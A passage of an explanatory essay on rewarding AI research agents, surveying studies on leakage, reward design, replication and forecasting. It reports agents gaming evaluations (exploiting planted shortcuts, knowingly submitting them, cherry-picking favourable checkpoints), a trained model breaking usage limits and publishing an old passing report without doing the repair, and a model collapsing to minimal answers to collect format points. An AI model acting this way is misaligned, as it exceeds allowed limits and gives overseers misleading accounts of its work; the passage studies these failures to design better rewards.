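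Every test passes because the code does what the agent intended. The mistake is splitting the data by scan when the study's question is about new patients. A unit test could catch it only if someone had thought to require that no patient appear in both the training and held-out sets. The held-out score doesn't reveal it either, because that score is computed on the same faulty split.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested how often existing agents exploit problems of this kind. They gave seven agents three artificial prediction tasks, each with a shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but fails on a hidden one. In the first task, the target for each row of data is

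$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

The agent can learn the first term from the features $x$. The second, $b_e$, is an arbitrary amount for each entity, such as a user. Since the same entities appear in the training and public test data, the agent can estimate $b_e$ by averaging an entity's training targets. This doesn't work on the hidden test, which contains new entities.

| Task | Planted shortcut | Runs judged as gaming |
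|---|---|---|
| Repeated entities | Look up an entity's earlier targets | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicates | Copy the target of a nearly identical training row | 72.5% |
| Random labels | Fit the public test labels, although there is nothing to learn | 16.3% |

Prasad and colleagues ran each agent 180 times, varying the instructions and the size of the dataset. Two language models with access to the code and the hidden scores classified 57.1% of the runs as gaming. The rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it logged no experiments in some runs, and among its other runs the rate was 46.8%.

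The definition of gaming is broad enough to include solutions that reach a misleading score through ordinary optimization, and in half the runs agents were simply asked for the best public score. Looking up a user's past values might also be sensible if future data will contain the same users. But the other half of the runs included a warning against shortcuts such as leakage and overlapping entities, and the gaming rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment had no apparent effect. Six of the seven agents showed signs of recognizing the shortcut in most of their gaming runs, yet submitted the solution anyway.

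Trainers can use the hidden test to detect these shortcuts. Across the two tasks that measured numerical error, the median gap between the public and hidden scores was 1.005 for gaming runs and 0.012 for the others. A trainer could reward the hidden score instead of the public one, but someone must first decide what new data should look like and build the test accordingly.

Leakage can also make a poor research decision look good. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an agent choosing between classifiers. The baseline got 86 of 120 examples right and one alternative got 90, but the apparent gain came from leakage of the validation data, and the alternative was ultimately rejected. In another case, an agent gave two methods the same random seed, but they drew different random numbers because one ran its jobs in sequence. The code worked, but the comparison wasn't fair until the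 agent reset the seed for each problem.

### When reward rises and real work falls

BAITBENCH tests agents that developers had already trained, so it can't show how rewarding a score changes their behaviour. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studied this directly by training Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO. Every task can be completed within the rules, but breaking a rule can earn more reward than any permitted approach.

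In one task, the agent completes computing jobs and may call an outside service up to a stated limit. Exceeding the limit gets more real work done but breaks the rules. In another, the agent repairs software and publishes a test report. The reward depends on the report, so the agent can earn it by publishing an old passing report without finishing the repair. Shen measured real work separately from the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

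| Task | Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Reward with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing jobs | Real work with full permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Computing jobs | Attempts that broke a rule under restricted permission | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Repair and report | Real work with full permission | 0.926 | 0.208 | 0.813 |
| Repair and report | Attempts that broke a rule under restricted permission | 2.1% | 100% | 0% |

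A trainer who watched only the reward would have seen progress in both the computing task and the repair task. In the computing task, the reward measured real output accurately, and the model became more productive but also more likely to break the rules. In the repair task, reported scores approached the maximum while real work fell from 0.926 to 0.208. Under restricted permission, real work was 0.072 after training.

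The final column shows a model trained with a penalty of 1 for any attempt that broke a rule. The penalty removed the violations in the repair task and preserved most of the real work, although the model still did less of it than before training. The environment could detect every violation, which is much easier in a constructed task than in an open-ended study. The penalty was less effective when Shen added it after the model had learned the shortcuts.

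Shen deliberately made the shortcuts profitable, so these rates don't measure how common such behaviour is in ordinary training. But even when profitable shortcuts were available in only 25% of the training data, the model broke the rules profitably in 97.9% of restricted computing attempts after 128 updates.

The model could also game an unfamiliar task. Shen used BAITBENCH to test a model trained on two resource tasks, including the computing jobs. In one submission, the model left forbidden test labels among its program's input features. The program's error was almost zero on both the public and the hidden test, because the hidden test file also contained labels. Shen exposed the problem by removing those labels, which left the program unable to predict. This single documented case does not show how often the behaviour occurs, but it does show that a hidden test can be faulty.

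### Reporting the best of many runs

An agent can get a misleading score without breaking a rule or using leaked data. Training the same model twice often gives slightly different results because of random starting values and other noise. If an agent repeats nearly identical experiments and submits only the best result, part of the apparent improvement is luck.

If results follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Suppose a new method has no effect and accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between runs. The best of 100 runs would still score about 1.25 points above the true average. The agent could report that score without changing any data, and its code would reproduce the score exactly if the agent also saved the random seed.

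*A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) reports that one design reached an error of 0.00066 during an automated search for better neural networks. The researchers retrained it ten times and never matched that result, so the search result was better than the design's usual performance. They also retrained a second design, and both had average errors more than a hundred times lower than the baseline's, so the improvement was real.

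Trainers can reduce this problem by choosing a solution first, then scoring several new runs with seeds the agent hasn't seen and rewarding the average instead of the best result. Repeating an experiment then helps the agent find a reliable method but no longer lets it keep a lucky score.

Prime Intellect gave agents a slightly inflated estimate of the noise in a model-training task, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agents measured the noise themselves. These runs were concentrated near the top of the results. Stronger agents may have been more likely both to measure the noise and to find better methods, so measuring it may not explain their success. The behaviour is still encouraging, because a score that depends on finding real improvements gives agents a reason to learn how much their results vary.

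### When a score is a subtask and when it is the claim

A held-out score is a verifiable subtask when it tests a component that the study needs whatever its conclusion, but a score that is the study's main result is the headline claim expressed as a number. The calibration study described earlier needs a working classifier whether or not the new method helps, so trainers can reward the agent for getting the classifier to a known accuracy. If they reward lower calibration error from the new method, they are rewarding the agent for finding that the method helps.

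The claim-swap test doesn't detect when a reward favours agents whose methods succeed. Suppose two equally careful agents test different methods. One method reduces calibration error from 0.08 to 0.04, while the other leaves it at 0.08. If the reward is 1 minus the error, the first agent gets 0.96 and the second gets 0.92. Changing either agent's written conclusion leaves its reward unchanged, so the reward is still claim-blind.

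Trainers therefore need to check whether an equally good study could earn the same reward if its method didn't work. For the classifier, they can meet this condition by giving full credit for reaching the published accuracy and no extra credit for exceeding it. Rewarding a new method's measured gain fails the condition because the reward depends on how well the method works.

The same score can be an outcome reward or a component score. In a Kaggle competition, the score is the whole objective, so Yang and colleagues' reward is an outcome reward. If a researcher uses the resulting program to process data for a study of something else, its accuracy becomes a component score. The code and the grader may be identical in both cases, so trainers must look at the question the study asks to tell which kind of score they are rewarding.

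A high score is also weak evidence that the agent had a new idea. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions by AI research agents and, after manual review, found only three (1.2%) to be novel. Most combined established techniques. When agents departed from those techniques, they were more likely to exploit a loophole in the evaluation than to produce a validated new approach. The agents were trying to improve AI systems as measured by a score, so the proportion of novel solutions may differ in more open-ended research.

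Agents can also do good engineering and still reach a bad conclusion. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the researchers who had posed the questions scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried six hand-designed signals from inside a model, found no advantage, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". Under a reward for working code, all six experiments could have earned full credit despite the error in the conclusion.

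## Rewarding the reproduction of published results

An agent rewarded for reproducing a published result can cheat by copying the answer from the paper. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) prevented this by masking the values reported in 48 social science papers. Agents had to write the analysis from scratch and recover the missing numbers. A program scored them by comparing their numbers with the originals, so no rubric judge was needed. Agents built on leading models did well.

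Other researchers had already confirmed that all 48 papers reproduce, so an agent that failed to match the numbers had almost certainly made a mistake. Published claims in general are less reliable. Reproduction usually means getting the same result from the original data, while replication tests the claim on new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims. The researchers found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 151 of them, or 55.1%. Other ways of judging success gave estimates between 28.6% and 74.8%. If trainers took tasks from this literature and rewarded agents for confirming each claim, they would often reward results that careful researchers couldn't obtain.

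### How Replica scores an attempt

The most developed training experiment of this kind comes from the AI lab Inherent. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tasks called Replica and an agent called Faraday that the researchers trained on it. Each of the 310 tasks removes one results figure from one of 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science. The agent gets the rest of the paper, the figure's caption, internet access, one hour and a one-seventh slice of an H200, a powerful AI chip. It has to run the experiment, draw the missing figure and write up what it did. It may not look up the original paper or use code derived from it. The researchers trained Faraday on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers and kept the other 68, from AI-for-science papers, for testing.

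Many of the original experiments used far more computing power, so the agent must often design a smaller version that still tests the same claim. A good small experiment may give different numbers from the original, which rules out an exact check. Falck and colleagues used a rubric judge instead. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a separate rubric for each task without seeing the original figure, so that the criteria would concern the claim and the method rather than details such as axis ranges. The agent never saw the rubric. The judge, a coding agent running on GPT-5.5, saw both the rubric and the original figure. It had ten minutes to inspect the agent's work, and could rerun the code. It gave a score between 0 and 1 on each of five dimensions:

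- visual fidelity, or how closely the new figure resembles the original
- claim reproduction, or how well the results support the paper's claim
- implementation fidelity, or whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- experimental effort, or whether the agent made good use of its time and computing power
- scientific integrity, or whether the agent followed the rules and avoided cheating

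The reward was the average of the five scores, so each dimension was worth up to 0.2.

Faraday is based on Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. Its instructions are to leave all coding to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the training mainly shaped how it plans experiments, directs the coding and checks the results. Falck and colleagues trained it with a modified form of GRPO, using eight rollouts per task.

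They made two changes to keep the training stable. The judge scored each rollout three times, and the average became the reward. The judge also decided how much each turn of the rollout had contributed. If turn $k$ contains $n_k$ tokens and has weight $u_k$, the weights satisfy

$$\sum_k u_k n_k = \sum_k n_k$$

and each token in turn $k$ gets $u_k$ times the rollout's advantage. In a rollout with two turns of 1,000 tokens each, for example, the judge could give the decisive turn a weight of 1.5 and the other a weight of 0.5. The total amount of credit stays the same. When Falck and colleagues removed these weights late in training, the reward collapsed after about 50 steps. But they introduced both changes only at step 491 of 659, so for most of its training Faraday learned from one judgement per rollout and equal credit for every turn.

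In a split reward, trainers could set these weights to zero for the turns in which the agent writes its conclusion, which would have the same effect as masking those turns. Falck and colleagues let the judge choose the weights, and it gave higher ones to early and middle turns and to turns that delegated work to Codex.

### What Faraday learned

Before training, the underlying model had the lowest scores of all the agents tested, even with Codex to write its code. After training, Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the AI-for-science tasks. Faraday had trained on the machine-learning tasks but not on the AI-for-science tasks, so the 60% is better evidence of what it learned. On the AI-for-science tasks, its average score was about 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

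Faraday used GPT-5.5 for its coding, so its lead over GPT-5.5 shows how much a small trained supervisor can add to a much larger model. Rewriting GPT-5.5's prompt improved its results only slightly, even after Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise it 24 times based on earlier attempts. In a small test with up to eight hours and eight GPUs per task, Faraday outscored Claude on five of eight figures.

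The same kind of judge supplied both the reward and all these scores, so the scores are only as convincing as the judge. To test the judge, Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank six rollouts on each of ten tasks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, two rankings put a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs in the same order.

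| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two human experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and human experts | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge and human experts | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubric judge's agreement with experts is weak, since random rankings would agree with them on 50% of pairs. The test was hard because Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which the rubric judge and a simpler judge disagreed most. The experts also disagreed with each other a good deal, which limits how closely any judge could match them. When the two judges ranked a pair of rollouts differently, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

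The judge's consistency helps training by making the reward less noisy. However, a judge that agrees with itself far more than with people has stable preferences that people don't share, and training can push an agent towards those preferences as well as towards good science.

In a second study, experts ranked rollouts from Faraday, Claude and GPT-5.5 without knowing which agent had produced each one. They put Faraday first in 29 of 41 comparisons, when random choice would give about 14. Falck and colleagues had selected cases in which the judge scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both rivals. The experts therefore usually agreed with the judge when it clearly favoured Faraday. As Falck and colleagues acknowledge, the study can't show whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

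### A reward for confirming

Replica is not a split reward, because a replication makes its own headline claim, that the published result holds or doesn't, even though the original paper supplies the claim being tested. Replica rewards the agent for supporting the published claim, and the visual score can add more if the figure looks like the original. An agent that runs a sound experiment and finds no effect could lose points on both. To split the reward, trainers would have to drop these two dimensions or make them neutral, and keep the scores for implementation, effort and integrity.

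The rubrics reduce the problem by giving agents credit for disclosing discrepancies. Falck and colleagues publish three examples. In one, an agent can earn full marks for claim reproduction even if its results differ from the paper's because of the smaller scale, provided it shows the comparison and states the limitation. An agent that finds the opposite of the published result without mentioning the conflict gets zero. In another, an agent earns full marks if it reproduces most of the claim and clearly identifies the part that failed. None of the three specifies a score for a sound, full experiment that shows the paper is wrong.

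To illustrate the incentive, suppose that a published effect doesn't exist. One agent reports this honestly and gets half marks for the figure and the claim. Another saves many versions of its model during training and reports the one that happens to show the effect.

| Dimension | Honest null result | Selected version, unnoticed | Selected version, noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
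| Claim reproduction | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Implementation fidelity | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Experimental effort | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Scientific integrity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Reward | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

If the judge doesn't notice the selection, the second agent gains 0.20. If the judge notices but lowers only the integrity score, the second agent still earns as much as the honest one. Faraday's instructions warn that fabricated results will score zero overall. In this example, that penalty would deter the second agent if the judge caught it more than about a fifth of the time. But picking a flattering version is easier to excuse than inventing data, and a judge might not treat it as fabrication. Multiplying the average of the other scores by the integrity score would fix this, because a low integrity score would then reduce the whole reward.

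Falck and colleagues' examples of Faraday's behaviour suggest the opposite. In one task, a neural network had to learn to produce precisely timed signals. When the first training attempt failed, Codex tried to set up the network by hand for Faraday, which would have produced the right figure without any learning. Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. GPT-5.5, doing the same task alone, nudged the network towards the expected behaviour and then selected a favourable version. Another task tested whether an agent could reuse skills it had learned through exploration. Claude supplied a ready-made library of skills, while Faraday had the agent learn them first. On a materials science task, Faraday repeated each measurement five times and reported the spread, whereas GPT-5.5 ran each once.

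The examples show that rewarding replication can produce careful work, but not how often it does, because Falck and colleagues chose them from the tasks on which Faraday led by the widest margins. On the training tasks, Faraday led the other agents on experimental effort, claim reproduction and visual fidelity, but only roughly matched Claude on integrity and implementation fidelity. The scores for claim reproduction and visual fidelity favour confirmation. Since most of the papers are probably right, better experiments would also raise those scores, so the results don't show whether Faraday does better science or has a stronger habit of confirming.

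Claude had read the judge's feedback on many attempts when it rewrote the prompt for GPT-5.5, so the prompt is another clue to how the judge scored them. The final version includes the line "An honest miss scores far better than a manufactured match," which suggests that the judge discouraged faking. But it also includes an instruction to treat the setup as wrong, and fix it, if two conditions look identical when they differ in the paper. That advice is sensible for a famous result, but if the result were false, it would lead the agent to keep changing the experiment until it matched the paper.

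Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole attempt afterwards may leave less to game than a test designed in advance, because a judge able to read and rerun the code may notice tricks that nobody foresaw. They add that this has yet to be shown at scale. Even with the rubric hidden, however, Faraday could learn what the judge rewards. At ten tasks per step and eight rollouts per task, 659 steps would give it more than 200 attempts at each training task, each followed by a reward.

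Falck and colleagues also gave Faraday altered tasks, which could test for a bias towards confirming claims. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote figures from ten papers, changing only the dataset or environment in one version and only the claim, usually by reversing it, in another. Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 tasks. Falck and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Faraday can do more than repeat known work, and caution that they never validated the judge on such tasks.

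A high score is especially hard to interpret when the altered claim is false. The original paper on Adam, a common method for training neural networks, found that leaving out a correction step makes training unstable in some settings. In the altered version, the step makes no difference. If the original finding is right, a faithful experiment should contradict the altered figure. Faraday may have earned its score by reporting the contradiction, or by producing evidence for a claim Claude had made up. Reading the write-ups for the ten altered claims would show which, and would test the bias more directly than any of the average scores.

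Some systems may tend to confirm published results even without being trained on Replica. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) used a language-model pipeline to reanalyse published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. The pipeline reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original study in 96% of cases, compared with 74% for human reanalysts. The human reanalysts may have made more varied choices or more mistakes, or the pipeline may have been biased towards agreeing with the original study. A reward for supporting published claims would make such a bias worse.

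Falck and colleagues write that their choice of highly cited papers has largely protected them from results that don't replicate. They estimate that three major machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 tasks a year. But training on papers like these would need judges that recognize when a result doesn't replicate, and agents that test results thoroughly and report failures honestly.

### What a reward for honest failure needs

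Trainers can't reward agents for identifying failed claims unless they have some claims known to fail. For *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026) collected 39 claims from social and behavioural science that human teams had already tried to replicate. Twenty met the teams' criteria for success and 19 did not. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) explains that the benchmark includes both kinds so that agents have to recognize when a result doesn't hold.

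The agent first extracts the claim and methods from the paper and searches the web for new data. It then writes down its plan before running the analysis, as the human teams did. Finally, it decides whether the result meets the agreed criterion of a statistically significant effect at the 5% level in the same pattern as the original. The benchmark supplies the new data for the analysis, so a failed search doesn't affect the later stages. A language model scores 3,128 checkpoints, mostly by comparing the agent's work with the human teams' records.

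| Model | Execution score | Interpretation score | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.1 | 91.3 | 30 of 39 |
| o3 | 95.2 | 94.5 | 26 of 39 |
| GPT-4o | 80.5 | 82.3 | 24 of 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.1 | 87.0 | 19 of 39 |

An agent that declared every claim replicable would get 20 verdicts right, one more than GPT-5-mini. These models are older than the ones Falck and colleagues tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The mismatch between the scores for the judged steps and the verdicts matters more. GPT-5 and o3 executed the analyses equally well, and o3 scored higher on interpretation, yet o3 got four fewer verdicts right. The sample is small, so this could be due to chance, but a trainer who rewarded only the judged steps would have preferred o3, even though it was wrong about the claims more often.

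Nguyen and colleagues found the same gap when they had agents translate the original analysis code into Python. The programs ran successfully more often, but translation errors could change the numbers, so the verdicts didn't reliably improve. GPT-5's verdicts also agreed less with the human teams' when it had to write the analysis code itself. The search for data was the weakest stage, with GPT-5 finding every source it needed in only 3 of the 19 studies that included a search.

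Nguyen and colleagues built ReplicatorBench as a benchmark, and using it for training would require some changes. How much an agent gains by always confirming depends on the share of claims that hold. If trainers give a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, an agent that always confirms would average 0.51 on ReplicatorBench. On a collection of famous papers in which 95% of the claims hold, it would average 0.95 and have little reason to learn anything else.

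Agents also need a way to express doubt. ReplicatorBench counts an inconclusive verdict as wrong. In training, this would teach an agent whose code had crashed to guess, because a guess might be right. Trainers could instead ask the agent for the probability that the claim holds and score it with a proper scoring rule. Under the squared-error score discussed earlier, an answer of 50% scores 0.75, while a confident blind guess averages 0.5.

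A harder problem is to distinguish a false claim from a weak experiment. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect that really exists. Let $\pi$ be the share of claims that are true, $p$ the power of the replication and $a$ the chance that a false claim appears to succeed. After a failed replication, the probability that the claim is nevertheless true is

$$\frac{\pi(1-p)}{\pi(1-p)+(1-\pi)(1-a)}$$

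If half of all claims are true and $a$ is 2.5%, a claim that fails to replicate in a test with 50% power still has a 34% chance of being true. With 99.6% power, the chance is about 0.4%. The replications of 274 claims described earlier had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect size. An agent with an hour and part of one GPU will often have much less power, so an honest agent should usually report that it didn't find the effect at this scale, not that the paper is wrong. A verifier could check whether the experiment was strong enough by planting a known effect in the data and seeing whether the agent's code detects it.

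Trainers would also need far more than 39 cases. Human replications are expensive, and an agent with internet access might find their published results. The altered Replica tasks suggest that trainers could produce false claims more cheaply by reversing reliable findings, then reward the agent for reporting that the reversed versions fail. But an agent that remembers the famous result could give the right verdict without learning anything from its experiment. Using less familiar papers would reduce this problem, but trainers would be less sure of the true answer.

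With these safeguards, a verdict on someone else's claim could be a verifiable subtask, because its answer comes from a careful earlier replication.

### Right results with wrong explanations

Even a correct result doesn't show that the agent understands why it is correct. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this with a simulation of a light sensor buried in glacial ice. The agents had to work out whether a particle passing the sensor was a muon or an electron from the arrival times of its photons. A muon travels in a straight line and produces a sharp early burst of light. An electron produces a shower of particles whose light reaches the sensor over about 10 nanoseconds. One measure that separates them is

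$$f(W) = \frac{\text{photons arriving within } W \text{ nanoseconds of the first}}{\text{all detected photons}}$$

With $W$ at 1 nanosecond and the particle passing 10 metres from the sensor, the fraction was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

Eulig ran 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6. In five of them, the prompt supplied this formula and the physics behind it. All five agents used it correctly and noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres, where the sensor detected only about four photons per particle. Another five agents received only the research question, and none found the measure. Reproducing a published method is more like the episodes that supplied the formula, so an agent could do well on reproduction and still be poor at choosing what to measure.

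Three of the five agents without the formula came close. They used the first 20–25% of the time between an event's first and last photon instead of a fixed window of 1 nanosecond. At 10 metres, this window held 92% of the photons for electrons and 69% for muons, so it separated the particles well. The agents attributed this to the electron's compact shower, which they said gives a sharper burst of early light. But their own data showed the opposite, since muons had the larger share of photons in the first nanosecond.

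Their measure worked because electrons produced about eight times as many photons, so a few were likely to arrive very late and stretch the time range. Suppose most of the light arrives within 20 nanoseconds. If the last photon arrives then, the first quarter of the range lasts 5 nanoseconds. A single stray photon at 100 nanoseconds would extend that quarter to 25 nanoseconds, and it would contain nearly all the photons. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only a few photons, the fractions were both 0.51 and the method stopped working.

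Eulig calls it "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" when the result holds under the conditions the agent presents as evidence, but the explanation contradicts the agent's own data or claims more than the data support. This happened in 4 of the 20 Claude episodes and 3 of 8 episodes with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eulig alone classified the episodes, and all of them used the same simulation, so the study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

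An agent could be honest about one question and still get the next one wrong. Five Claude agents received a false statement that electrons produce the larger share of early light, and all five rejected it after looking at the data. One of them then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and claimed that the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds. Its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons. None of the five Claude agents instructed to challenge their own conclusions made the error, but both Gemini agents with the same instruction did.

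A reward for matching a known result would miss these errors if the method worked under the original conditions. Replica's judge would have a better chance of catching them because it reads the code and the write-up. But its implementation score measures whether the agent followed the paper's method, and an agent can do that while misunderstanding why the method works.

### Testing the explanation under changed conditions

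Eulig's remedy is to test the agent's explanation under conditions that the agent didn't use to support it. A reviewer identifies the explanation, works out which result it implies under those conditions, and runs the simulation, or looks up the result if the agent has already run it. If the prediction fails, a person examines the claim before anyone accepts it.

In one episode, Gemini 2.5 Flash argued from the physics of particle showers that electron light should be more spread out than muon light at every distance. The results it had already produced were enough to test this claim.

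| Distance | Electron spread | Muon spread | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 5.68 ns | 4.73 ns | Holds |
| 20 metres | 9.10 ns | 10.25 ns | Fails |
| 25 metres | 6.61 ns | 8.84 ns | Fails |

The test flagged four of the seven faulty explanations. The other three came from the agents that had misunderstood the early light and had already limited the distances over which they claimed their method worked. To catch these, Eulig calculated the correct measure from the same data and showed that muons had more early light than electrons. This check requires knowing the correct measure in advance, which is realistic for a replication but not for new research.

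Together, the checks caught all seven cases, but Eulig designed them after classifying the episodes, so this isn't evidence of how well they would work on new ones. An explanation that passes may still be wrong, and another change of conditions could expose the error.

The test can also flag a sound explanation by chance. Each run simulated only 50 particles, and at 25 metres even the correct measure failed to put muons ahead of electrons in 11 of 26 runs. One of the four flagged cases depended on a similar fluctuation, which disappeared when Eulig combined the runs. The agent in that case had still overstated its evidence, because it called its measure robust after seeing a contrary result. But a training reward based on single runs would penalize some agents for bad luck, so the verifier would need enough runs that a reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

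In a split reward, the verifier could score a prediction that the agent records before the new run, like the forecasts in the calibration study. Trainers would have to choose the new conditions themselves, since an agent could otherwise pick ones almost identical to those it had already tested. On a Replica task, they might change the dataset after the agent had finished and ask it what the figure would now show. An agent that had tested the real mechanism would have some basis for an answer, but one that had just selected a flattering version of its model would have learned little that helped it predict the new result.

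## Rewarding accurate predictions of experimental results

Predictions suit a reward that covers checkable subtasks but not scientific claims, because the agent earns credit for predicting the result correctly, whatever that result is. The verifier only has to compare the recorded prediction with the measured result, so it can score predictions on questions that nobody could answer when the agent made its prediction.

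### The Brier score

The squared error in the earlier examples is the Brier score. If the agent forecasts a probability $p$, and $y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the forecast costs $(p-y)^2$. If the true chance is $q$, the expected cost is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the term before it is zero only when $p$ equals $q$, so the agent does best by reporting the true chance. If that chance is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. Absolute error would train the agent to exaggerate, although it looks just as reasonable, because its average penalty is 0.42 for a forecast of 70% and only 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

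Standard GRPO can undo this property. Suppose two rollouts forecast events with a true chance of 0.7, one always forecasting 70% and the other 100%. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives the closer forecast an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the gap between their rewards. The 100% forecast is closer 70% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.4, and training favours overconfidence. Without the division, the 70% forecast has an average advantage of +0.045. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues dropped the division partly for this reason in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). Normalizing each reward separately, which the GDPO paper recommends for combined rewards, could bring the distortion back into the forecasting part of a split reward.

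Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. The model saw only articles published before a cutoff date, and a separate resolver, which did not see the forecast, used later articles to decide what had happened. The reward did not depend on the reasoning. Training with the Brier score lowered the model's average Brier score on 965 held-out questions from 0.186 to 0.165, where lower is better. The event happened in 28.5% of these cases, so always answering 28.5% would score 0.204.

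Much of the gain came from more realistic probabilities. The average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies fell from 0.110 to 0.057. When one event that happened was paired with one that didn't, the chance that the model gave the higher forecast to the one that happened rose only from 72.5% to 75.1%. All proper scoring rules reward honesty in theory, but training with other rules produced somewhat different forecasters. The logarithmic score gave the smallest gap, at 0.043.

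Trainers must also choose a penalty for answers without a readable probability. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a strict penalty of 1, the maximum, and a softer penalty of 0.25, intended to keep training from collapsing. Answering 50% also gets a penalty of 0.25, so a calibrated model never gains by giving an unreadable answer under the softer scheme. A badly overconfident model could gain if the average penalty for its forecasts were above 0.25.

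### Teaching a model to compare research ideas

Questions about research are harder to collect than questions about the news. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) takes its questions from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods on benchmarks. Each question gives a benchmark's goal and describes two methods, and the model has to predict which one scored higher. A language model wrote the descriptions from the papers, leaving out results, names and dates, and the researchers checked the test descriptions by hand. The dataset has 10,619 pairs for training and 869 for testing, from 724 leaderboards.

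The reinforcement learning reward was +3 for choosing the better method and −3 for choosing the worse one. Formatting changed the reward by up to 1 point in either direction, depending on whether the model included a marker that opens its reasoning and a label before its answer. The model gave no probability, so this is not a proper scoring rule. The reward is still neutral about results, because a correct choice earns the same amount whichever method is better.

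Mule and colleagues asked each question twice, with the methods in both orders, and counted the question as correct only if the model was right both times. A model that guesses at random each time would score 25%. One that always picks the first method would score 0%, which helps explain how an untrained model can do worse than guessing.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Reasoning before the answer |
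|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.3% | Yes |
| Supervised training on answers | 77.1% | None requested |
| Reinforcement learning only | 72.7% | Disappeared |
| Supervised training on explanations | 37.5% | Yes |
| Explanations, then reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 71.4% | Coherent |
| Explanations, then reinforcement learning (Dr. GRPO) | 71.4% | Often superficial |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 61.1% | Yes |

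The model gamed the reward when the researchers trained it with reinforcement learning alone. Late in training, its answers became much longer and its reward fell sharply. Then the answers shrank to nine tokens, just enough to earn the format points and name a method without any reasoning, and the reward recovered. When the researchers penalized answers under 600 characters, the model repeated the same three or four sentences before choosing a method.

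They solved the problem by first training the model to imitate explanations. For each of 170 pairs, they found a paper that compared both methods and explained why one did better. This stage raised accuracy only to 37.5%, but it gave the model a style of argument that it kept through later training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With Dr. GRPO, the variant that omits the division by the standard deviation, accuracy was the same but the explanations got worse. The model often justified its choice by calling one method "more recent", even when the descriptions gave no dates.

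The accuracy figures make the trained models look slightly better than they are. The models made the same choice in both orders for more than 85% of pairs, and a perfectly consistent model that knew nothing would score 50%, so 50% is a fairer baseline than 25%. Newer methods also tend to win. Choosing the newer method, and tossing a coin once per pair when both date from the same year, would score about 67% on the test set, more than GPT-5. The models weren't told the dates, but a description can reveal a method's era. The version trained on answers was right on 84.9% of pairs when the newer method won and 69.7% when the older one did, so it relied partly on age but had also learned something else.

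How well the skill transfers is less certain. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the versions also trained with reinforcement learning scored between 41% and 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. For 52 of these pairs, all the papers date from 2025 or later, and the best trained version got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25. The result was stronger on an outside test set of 1,750 pairs, at 67.5%, compared with 51.4% for the older GPT-4.1, which could look up papers.

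### Learning from records of past experiments

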